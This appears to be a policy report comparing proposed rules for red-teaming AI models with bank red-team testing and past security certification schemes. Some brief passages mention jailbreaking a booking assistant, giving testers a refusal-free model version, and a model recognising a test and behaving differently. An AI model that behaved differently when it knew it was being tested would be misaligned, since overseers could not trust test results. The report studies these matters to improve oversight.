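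The government has good reasons to keep part of the scheme secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and publishing an exact threshold might show foreign governments which abilities American agencies can detect. Companies will also share an unreleased model more readily if they trust the government to protect it.

These reasons apply to the test questions, the threshold and the developers' own information, but not to the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing who reviews a model, how a company can dispute the result or what makes a partner trusted. The order requires classification only for the benchmark. NIST's AITE testbed already shows that an agency can keep test data private while publishing the rules.

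When the review procedure is secret, a small developer can't prepare for it, and a customer can't tell what passing it means. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how the government defines a violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, and objects that the NSA both sets and applies the threshold.

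Outside criticism matters most when a standard contains a mistake. Two Microsoft engineers could identify the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole design. If the framework has a similar flaw, the people most likely to notice haven't seen the framework. The administration should publish everything except the test questions, the threshold and confidential company information.

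### An accord with deadlines but no standard

The administration has been more open about a second voluntary scheme. On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to make sure they work, appoint an independent external auditor, and have a board committee receive the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that Congress might later write these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

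The accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that it doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards are in place, and even then may audit each company only against that company's own rules.

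A finished red-teaming standard would fill part of this gap, since the auditors could check all six companies against the same text. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But standards they write among themselves would not be consensus standards under Circular A-119, because hospitals, small developers and independent testers would have no vote and no right of appeal.

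### Article 55 and the European code of practice

The European Union requires adversarial testing by law but leaves most of the detail to other documents. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

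These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but no European standard yet supplies the protocols that Article 55 refers to. For use until one does, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which they published in July 2025. The code sets conditions for valid evaluations and commits companies to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has tried and failed to find qualified people.

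Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. This gives the code more force than American guidance, because a company that ignores it has no agreed way to prove that it has met its legal duty.

The Commission has also been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law also requires some banks to undergo red-team testing, under much more detailed rules.

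Article 55 has an advantage over Executive Order 14409 because anyone can read the duty and a company can challenge a decision in court. The Act also doesn't prescribe a testing method, so the Commission can accept better methods without returning to Parliament. But "state of the art" and "adequate" are vague enough to be argued over for years, and a company that wants certainty has to wait for a standard.

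The Act also gives the booking assistant's vendor little guidance on red teaming, because Article 55 applies to the company that trained the underlying model. The vendor might have other duties, depending on what its product does.

### SB 53: explaining how a company uses standards

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to explain their safety practices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

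Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how it uses third parties to assess risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

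SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. But if NIST published a voluntary red-teaming standard, every large developer covered by the law would have to consider how to account for it in its framework. If a developer wrote there that it followed the standard, California would need no new law to penalise it for failing to do so.

A company could satisfy the law with a vague sentence about taking standards into account. Legislators could make this harder by requiring the company to list the clauses it doesn't follow and explain why. Companies could still use better methods than those in the standard, and customers and journalists could compare one company with another.

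### Congress and the states

The future of SB 53 depends partly on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

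The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority and that a president can't abolish state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but the administration can still discourage states by suing them, withholding money or lobbying. A Utah bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable".

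The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers much the same subjects.

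On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the revised bill's chances in Congress, but President Trump could still veto it.

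Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out a more direct plan in October. NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, government and independent experts would test those systems continuously, and auditors would verify before release that developers met the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* welcomes the use of NIST because its guidance is usually flexible and voluntary. But NIST's standards would no longer be voluntary if developers had to pass an audit against them before releasing a model. Companies would have reason to fight over the wording of every requirement, and NIST would lose some of the informality that makes them willing to talk to it.

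Industry's main argument for preemption is consistency. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the count of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that definitions and duties that differ from state to state burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that comes from its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

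Some supporters want to block state laws only temporarily. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that a temporary block would give Congress time to write a considered national law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would block them for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel as Schruers that "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

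Without preempting state law, a shared technical standard would address much of the concern about consistency. If California, Utah and Congress all referred to the same red-teaming standard, a company could run one test and send the same report to each of them. States could still disagree about who must test and what happens to companies that don't.

### Should the standard stay voluntary?

The best reason for keeping a red-teaming standard voluntary is that nobody yet knows enough about which practices work. A law passed before NIST's hijacking tests, for example, might have required companies to test with existing attacks, which would have missed the much stronger ones that NIST's centre then helped to write. NIST can correct a guideline much faster than Congress can amend a statute, although it gave bad password advice for 13 years.

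Compulsion could also make companies more guarded. They give NIST's centre early access to models partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. Small vendors would find compulsory testing hardest to afford. A law requiring approval before release would probably face a First Amendment challenge too, since courts may treat some of what developers publish as protected speech.

However, developers have an interest in testing lightly when a release date is close. A voluntary standard gives testers little support when managers want the red team to lose, a situation reported in Ren and colleagues' interviews. It also has the least effect on the careless companies that most need it, since they can decline to follow it, while careful companies would test without it.

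Voluntary access is also useful only if the government has people to use it. NIST's centre has about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Congress could fix this with funding and a legal mandate, whether or not it made testing compulsory.

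The events of June 2026 also weaken the case for a purely voluntary system. American developers were already under pressure to satisfy the government before a launch, but they had no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal. The action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a statute could leave developers freer than they are now, because they would know the limits of the government's power.

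The most convincing approach is to make a few duties law and leave the methods to a standard that experts can revise. Congress could require the largest developers to have outsiders red-team each new frontier model, publish a report in a set form and keep the logs for inspection. It could base the first two duties on Article 55 and SB 53, which companies already have to follow. NIST or ISO/IEC would define a good test, so Congress would not have to vote each time attackers found a new method.

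Governments should wait until independent testing bodies exist before legally requiring developers to hold back models that fail a test, except for a few clear and serious dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons.

The booking assistant's vendor would be too small for most of these laws to apply, and OMB's purchasing rules don't cover a private hospital. But without waiting for Congress, the hospital could copy the clause on outside testers into its contract with the vendor and refuse to pay until it had the testers' report.

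## How bank red-team testing went from voluntary scheme to law

Europe's largest banks must let testers attack their live computer systems while an official oversees the exercise. Governments are considering a similar duty for AI developers. The banks' duty grew out of a voluntary British scheme that began in 2014. It became EU law almost eleven years later, when supervisors already had years of experience with the method.

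### CBEST: supervisors and industry build a method

The year before the scheme began, the Bank of England urged the Treasury and financial regulators to plan tests of how well the sector could withstand cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. In the resulting scheme, CBEST, a red team attacks a bank's live systems using the methods of criminals or hostile states that might plausibly target the bank.

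A careless tester could shut down a payment system, so the regulators needed a way to identify competent ones. They worked with industry and CREST, a membership body for security companies, to develop exams for people who run simulated attacks. The Bank accredits testing companies that employ people who have passed, and each bank hires testers from the approved list. This allowed the regulators to start a national programme without employing their own testers.

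The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, says a firm takes part when its regulator asks, when it volunteers and the regulator agrees, or after an incident. A bank would probably find it hard to refuse its own supervisor, so the scheme is not entirely voluntary. But banks do not pass or fail. The regulator uses the results to agree on fixes and then follows them up, often for six to 12 months.

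The guide also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The bank must tell CREST about any manipulation by the testers. A similar rule could help AI red teams under pressure from their managers.

### From TIBER-EU to a legal duty

The European Central Bank (ECB) spread this kind of testing across the EU with TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming" that it published in May 2018. Each country could adopt the framework and run tests through its own authorities, under names such as TIBER-DE in Germany. Several countries could recognise the same test because they shared a common method, which helped banks that operate across borders.

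The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it took effect on 17 January 2025. Under DORA, selected financial firms must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, although their regulator can change the interval. Legislators required the detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU. Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), came into force in July 2025, nearly six months after the testing requirement.

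According to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the law sets out what a test must achieve and TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU and EU Digital Operational Resilience* reports that the ECB considers it challenging to run a test from the legal rules alone. National authorities can add short local versions, such as the Maltese MFSA's *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025), which leaves the most significant banks to the ECB.

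This arrangement lets the ECB improve its advice without waiting for new legislation. An AI law that left the methods to a standard would have the same advantage.

### One test, from letter to attestation

Authorities must normally select for testing the banks that matter most to the financial system, the institutions that settle trades, and the largest exchanges and insurers. They must normally also select payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or add another kind of firm, such as a crypto company.

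Suppose a large bank receives a letter telling it to begin a red-team test. It appoints someone to lead a control team, the small group of staff who will manage the test. Within three months, it sends the authority a project plan and a code name for the test. Within six months of the letter, it submits a board-approved scope document.

The document must list all the bank's critical or important functions and justify leaving any of them out of the test. If the bank includes card payments, it names the systems behind them and proposes "flags", which are targets for the attackers. One flag might be the ability to change the recipient of a payment.

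Only the control team, the board, the hired specialists and the authority should know about the test. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, should not, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. If someone warns them, the ECB can refuse to recognise the test.

Threat intelligence specialists then spend about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and what those attackers could learn about it. They look for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and useful details employees have posted online. The control team leader chooses at least three attack scenarios, of which only one may involve a speculative future threat. The specialists' report must include scenarios that interrupt a service, corrupt data and expose confidential information.

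The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they still have time to test the inner defences. The testers must record this help in their report. If the blue team notices the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the exercise. The control team's leader can suspend the test if it risks causing serious disruption.

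When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must write its own report on which steps it detected, and the two sides must replay the attack together. They also work together on weaknesses found in the test and on anything the testers had no time to try. Defenders could learn from a conventional report that they missed an intrusion, but during a replay they can also see which warning they overlooked.

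Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must identify the underlying cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. It lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, but it doesn't certify that the bank is secure. The ECB can withhold the attestation if the bank broke the rules. A voluntary test doesn't count towards a bank's legal duty.

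### Who may attack a bank

The EU sets minimum qualifications for the two kinds of outside specialist.

| Requirement | Red team | Threat intelligence provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other staff | At least two people with 2 years each | At least one person with 2 years |
| Previous assignments, across the team | 5 | 3 |
| References from the company | 5 | 3 |

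Both also need insurance against misconduct and negligence. If one company supplies both services, it must keep the two groups of staff separate.

Some firms may use their own employees as the red team if the authority approves. These testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months, and the threat intelligence must still come from outside. Every third test must use only external testers, since a mixed team counts as internal. A firm tested every three years could therefore go nine years between external tests. That seems too long, but the most significant banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must use external testers every time.

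British regulators have become stricter about banks and testers becoming too familiar with each other. They now strongly encourage a bank to change its testing company between CBEST exercises, and will ask it to explain if it doesn't.

### What the British tests found

For years, the regulators shared the general findings from CBEST only with participating firms. They released them more widely in 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) asked other financial firms to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

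The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had weak passwords or hadn't installed security updates, and staff kept login details in spreadsheets. Some helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Poor barriers inside networks helped testers move between systems, and poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks.

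The previous year, FIN (2024) similarly reported that the regulators had found "continued gaps" in firms' foundational defences. Because the firms taking part can change from year to year, similar findings don't prove that the tests fail to bring improvements. The 2025 report gives no results for individual firms over time, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank that repaired its weaknesses did better in its next test. The count of 469 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the seriousness of each success.

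The regulators want banks to fix underlying causes as well as individual flaws, and to check that each fix works. If testers find a forgotten server, for example, the bank should also ask why nobody knew it was there.

### Cost and scarce testers

Neither the British guide nor the EU regulation gives a price for a test, but the EU's minimum team and duration allow a rough estimate. If three testers worked full time for 12 weeks, they would spend 1,440 hours, 12 times the 120 hours proposed earlier for the hospital's booking assistant. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 testers, their time would cost $144,000. Experienced security consultants probably charge more, and the bank would also have to pay for threat intelligence, its own staff's time and fixing any weaknesses the test found.

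The evidence of a shortage of testers is indirect. The Bank of England lists the availability of providers as one factor in how long a test takes. In exceptional cases, the European Commission lets a firm hire people who don't meet every requirement, but the firm must show that qualified ones are unavailable and take steps to reduce the added risk. According to MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026), threat intelligence has been the bottleneck in Germany's first compulsory tests, though this is anecdotal evidence from a business news site.

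### Does the testing make banks safer?

The British findings show that red teams discover weaknesses, but can't show whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks than untested ones. There seems to be no good published comparison, and a simple one could mislead because regulators choose the most important institutions to test, and criminals may also prefer to attack those. Comparing similar banks that took their tests in different years would be fairer.

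The nearest evidence comes from the ECB's 2024 test of how 109 large banks would recover from a cyberattack. The test did not use red teams. Every bank answered a 395-item questionnaire, and 28 also faced closer checks, including a live demonstration that they could restore their systems.

*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) identified banks that had spent less on cybersecurity than their characteristics would predict. After the ECB announced the exercise, these banks increased their spending by 81% relative to the others. The increase was concentrated among the low spenders that supervisors examined most closely. These banks might have caught up anyway, but Abidi and colleagues found no sign that they had started before the announcement.

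The low spenders also reported fewer significant attacks relative to the other banks, but a change in what they chose to report could explain some of this. Three of the six authors work at the ECB, which ran the exercise. The results still suggest that close supervision can change a company's behaviour without fines or published rankings. They don't show that a 12-week attack achieves more than a questionnaire followed by a careful inspection.

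### What AI developers could copy

The most useful feature to copy is the test manager, an official who follows the test from start to finish. A bank can't easily drop an awkward system from the test, because the authority approves the scope and the attack plan and gets weekly progress updates. The EU also strongly encourages authorities not to involve test managers in the ordinary supervision of that bank during the test. NIST's testing centre could play this role for AI developers.

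Leg-ups would also work well. If testers couldn't jailbreak the model in the hospital's booking assistant within a week, the vendor could give them a version without refusals so they could test whether the other controls protected patient records. OpenAI has already given the UK's AI Security Institute similar help. A standard should require testers to report such help, so that readers don't mistake an assisted attack for an unassisted one.

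Mutual recognition would reduce the cost of involving several governments. When a bank operates in more than one EU country, one authority normally leads the test, and the others can observe or send their own test manager. American, British and European authorities could do the same for a frontier model if they first agreed on a minimum testing method.

Under DORA, banks that share a technology supplier can also pool their tests. Hospitals that buy the same booking assistant could likewise split the cost of testing it, though each would still need to check its own connection to patient records.

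Keeping individual results confidential while publishing the general lessons would address some of the reasons AI companies hold back information. An AI scheme should publish these lessons from its first year, since the wider financial sector waited about nine years for CBEST's findings. Anonymity would be harder to protect than it was among the 13 British financial firms, where a weakness could belong to almost any of them, because readers might quickly guess which of a handful of frontier developers had a flaw. NIST may have to combine results from several rounds before publishing them.

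The bank method would need the fewest changes if it were used to test an AI company's own network. Like a bank, a frontier developer has passwords, suppliers and a helpdesk, and its model weights are an obvious objective for the testers. Experienced security testers could begin this work now, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's behaviour.

### Where the bank model doesn't fit

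Banks had specialist supervisors with legal powers long before red-team testing became compulsory. The EU requires a test manager and at least one alternate for every test, and they must understand the work well enough to challenge the testers. Few AI authorities have enough people for that. NIST's small centre could probably oversee a few large developers but not thousands of companies that build products on their models.

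The timetable is also too slow for AI models. A CBEST exercise usually takes nine to 12 months. Under the EU rules, a bank that used all the time allowed for scoping and reporting would need about 14 months, even with the shortest permitted attack and no delays over approvals. An AI developer might replace the model before the testers had finished. It would be better to test the company's security in depth every year or two and run a shorter test on each new model. Governments also want many AI tests done before release, when there is no live service to attack.

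A bank and its supervisor can usually agree on which functions are critical, because a failure of payments has obvious consequences. Nobody has a similar list of critical functions for a general-purpose model, which might write a poem for one customer and control another's software. The booking assistant is easier to scope, since it has only a few functions and the hospital knows which ones could hurt patients. The bank's scope document is therefore a better template for AI products than for the models underneath them. A model developer could still list the serious harms it had considered and explain why it hadn't tested for some of them.

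The secrecy used in bank tests only partly carries over to AI tests. A developer can keep its monitoring staff unaware of a test and see whether they notice the attack, but the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

Experience requirements would also need to change, because few people have spent five years attacking language models. An AI standard could instead require testers to provide evidence from previous tests, or to look for flaws planted in a practice system.

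## Checking compliance: testers, certificates and their failures

After qualified testers have attacked a product, its buyer still needs to know whether the vendor followed the standard. Someone has to compare the vendor's report with the logs, the contracts and the product on sale. Standards bodies call this conformity assessment, and it can end with the vendor's own statement, a test result or a certificate. Governments and industries have run such schemes for computer security since the 1980s. In most of them, assessors often examined things other than security, and vendors learned to produce whatever they examined.

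### Four possible checkers

The vendor of the hospital's booking assistant could check its own work, pay an outside firm to do it, or go to an accredited laboratory, one that an official body has formally recognised as competent. For the most dangerous models, a government team might do the checking.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Weak, because their managers want to release the product | Complete | Often the best knowledge of the model |
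| An outside firm paid by the developer | Limited, because the developer can hire someone else next time | Whatever the contract allows | Uneven, and hard for a buyer to judge |
| An accredited laboratory | Better, because it can lose its accreditation, though the developer usually still pays | Whatever the scheme requires | Checked, but mostly against established methods |
| A government team | Free of the developer's money, but possibly with interests of its own | Depends on agreements or legal powers | Strong in a few agencies, but scarce |

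The skills needed for checking are also split between organizations. The security policy think tank CNAS (2025) finds that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but lack national security expertise. A developer's staff may know best how to get past their model's refusals but not know which answers would really help someone build a weapon. A frontier model therefore probably needs more than one kind of checker, while the booking assistant may need only an outside firm and someone to inspect its logs.

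### The Orange Book: government evaluators

The US government at first checked products itself. In August 1983 the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, published criteria for secure computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. The criteria set out classes from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for mathematically verified designs. Teams of government staff and contractors from federally funded research centres decided each product's class. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists only 76 evaluations in 15 years.

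The trouble arose partly because the evaluators had not written the criteria. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the drafters removed them. Evaluators and vendors then argued over what phrases such as "named objects" covered, and posted more than 2,500 messages about the criteria in an online forum. A red-teaming standard should keep its examples, such as a test log that passes and one that fails.

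The criteria required little design documentation for the lower classes, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding it there too because they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own engineers did not use. The scheme also rewarded features that few customers wanted. From class B1 upwards, a system had to enforce secrecy labels on files regardless of the owners' wishes, which never became popular with commercial customers.

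Lipner, who reviewed the original criteria, credits them with making vendors attend to security. But he thinks they did more harm than good, partly because researchers and vendors put so much effort into these documents and features.

### Common Criteria: laboratories the vendor chooses

In the late 1990s, several countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, so that a vendor could have a product evaluated once and sell it in all those countries. In the United States, the NSA and NIST set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which moved the testing to commercial laboratories. The vendor picked a laboratory, negotiated the price and wrote a "security target" stating what it claimed the product did. Government validators then reviewed the laboratory's work. From July 2002, agencies generally had to buy evaluated products for national security systems.

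Evaluations were slow and expensive. Shostack's *Common Criteria* reproduces figures from Jean Schaffer, then NIAP's director. An evaluation at level 2 of seven cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. One at level 4, which covered operating systems, cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported difficulty getting them. All ten said that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions, and seven said that the list lacked products they needed. Vendors typically spent about six months preparing documents before testing could start. NIAP had also lost about ten validators in a year, and a new one needed 12 to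 24 months of training. The number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142.

Critics doubted that the wait was worthwhile. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, exaggerated when he told GCN (2007), "You are testing the paperwork." NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. But the officials had not collected the data that could have settled the argument, because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. An AI scheme should require laboratories to report the number of flaws and fixes from the start, even if the details stay confidential.

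Vendors also had ways to avoid failing. If a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told GCN that vendors were taking their business to a second laboratory when the first wouldn't give them what they wanted. Schaffer reported that every product evaluated up to then had been approved. Shostack explains that a vendor could keep coming back until it passed, and that the public saw only the final report. The scheme rewarded vendors for narrowing their claims and trying again. A red-teaming scheme could prevent this by making vendors register each test before it starts and publish the outcome, even if they abandon the test.

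The members of the Common Criteria eventually stopped examining design documents in detail and began writing profiles for particular kinds of product, each with specified features and tests. According to Lipner, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attacks no better than others. In 2014, the US scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

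Profiles make tests quicker to run and easier to compare, but a vendor can choose one that leaves out an important part of its product. NIAP tightened its rules on this in February 2025. *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, by the testing laboratory atsec, quotes the new rule that a profile must cover the main purpose the vendor markets the product for.

### Certified six weeks after the warning

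*The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that the profiles did not solve the problem of new flaws. It examined two network-access products from the company Ivanti. In early October 2023, a laboratory searched public records for known flaws in the products. Ivanti disclosed two serious new flaws on 10 January 2024, and nine days later CISA ordered civilian agencies to protect themselves. On 6 February, the laboratory retested the products to a limited extent with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw and began replacing the patches because attackers were bypassing them.

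NIAP certified both products on 23 February. Its officials told the inspector general that they had not known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches, and no rule required them to look. The inspector general's staff told NIAP about the flaw and the patches in May 2024, but the products were still on the approved list in July 2025. NSA officials said NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove a product because of newly found flaws.

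A certificate for a booking assistant should name the version and features tested, and lapse when the vendor changes the model. A model can also become unsafe suddenly when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the certifier should search for new attacks on the day it signs, and it needs the power to suspend a certificate within days.

### FIPS 140: two years in the queue

FIPS 140 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. A private laboratory tests each module, and a small programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results. NIST (2022) acknowledged "a significant backlog" in June of that year. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the wait for a review to begin at nearly two years, and the whole process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000.

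Lawlor (2025) reported that in September 2025, 236 modules were with the government reviewers and another 243 were with laboratories. He estimated that the programme had about 15 people. It had issued seven validations in August and September, and at that rate it would have needed more than five years to clear the modules already with its reviewers. Those two months must have been unusually slow, since NIST counted 262 products tested in the financial year that ended that September.

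NIST then began shorter, focused reviews of some simpler modules, aiming to clear the queue by mid-2026, but it missed that date. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, still counted 285 modules in review in July. By 24 November, the total on NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had fallen to 182. Only 12 of the modules listed were waiting for a reviewer, and eight of those had joined the queue in the past month. The other four had waited since 2025, possibly because nobody had paid the fee that NIST requires before it assigns a reviewer. The changes seem to have worked, although the list doesn't show how many modules NIST approved and how many their vendors withdrew.

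Each validation covers a particular version of the software, so while the queue lasted, a vendor facing a two-year wait had a reason to keep selling the approved version even when it had a better one. In September 2026, every certificate under the previous edition of the standard expired for new purchases. FedRAMP told companies still waiting for approval to choose between the new module, which was not yet approved, and the old one, whose certificate had expired, and to record either choice as a risk.

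### PCI DSS and the breach of Target

The payment card companies have their own standard, PCI DSS, which dates from 2004. The largest merchants must pass an assessment every year, usually by an outside assessor that the merchant chooses and pays. The retailer Target passed in September 2013. That November, criminals entered its network with a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's new monitoring software raised alarms, but nobody acted on them in time.

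Defenders of the standard reply that a company can pass an assessment and then stop complying. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined in ten years was fully compliant at the time of the attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an investigator who looks for a lapse after a breach will usually find one. But Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing the annual assessment, which rewarded them for being ready on the day.

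An assessor can confirm in September that a company owns monitoring software, but not that its staff will respond to an alarm in November. A red team can test this by attacking without warning the defenders. For the booking assistant, an assessor could also make a few unannounced attacks on the live product during the year, using accounts with invented patients.

### Federal reports and defence contractors

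A 2002 law required federal agencies to assess and authorise their computer systems and report on them every year. The State Department's head of information security, John Streufert, told Congress that his department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of documents about some 150 systems. Agencies earned good marks for complete files, which could be out of date soon after someone signed them.

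Streufert's department then started scanning its computers every few days and grading each office on what the scans found. Its measured risk fell by about 90% in a year. The department had designed the score itself, and the scans covered only computers running Windows, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Still, an office could raise its grade only by fixing computers, which is a much better incentive than being graded on documents. An AI scheme could rerun a set of attacks on the released product every week and require the vendor to explain any attack that newly succeeds.

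The Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to assess their own compliance. From the end of 2017, companies that handled sensitive unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, and later they also had to score themselves and report the result. Scores could range from −203 to 110. In 2021 a Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, reported 104. A consultant it hired the following year calculated −142, but the company did not correct its reported score for almost another year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

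Contractors who assessed themselves had an incentive to claim compliance, so the Pentagon replaced part of self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most of those in the middle tier need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government staff assess the top tier. The rules took effect for contracts in November 2025, and outside certificates are scheduled to become a common requirement from November 2026.

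The Pentagon estimated that a middle-tier certificate would cost a small company a little over $100,000, nearly nine times the cost of 120 hours of outside testing for the booking assistant. The assessors only check whether protections are in place and don't attack them. It is too early to know whether the certificates will prevent thefts, but the three tiers are worth copying because they reserve the scarcest assessors for the companies that matter most.

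### How many reviews at once

Before a government promises to check every frontier model, it should work out how many checks would be under way at once. On average, this is the number of checks that start each month multiplied by the number of months each one takes. Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, report that developers released 18 frontier models during eight months of 2025 and 2026, or 2.25 a month.

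| Length of each review | Average number under way | Staff needed at five per review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 2 | About 11 |
| 3 months | 7 | 34 |
| 12 months | 27 | 135 |

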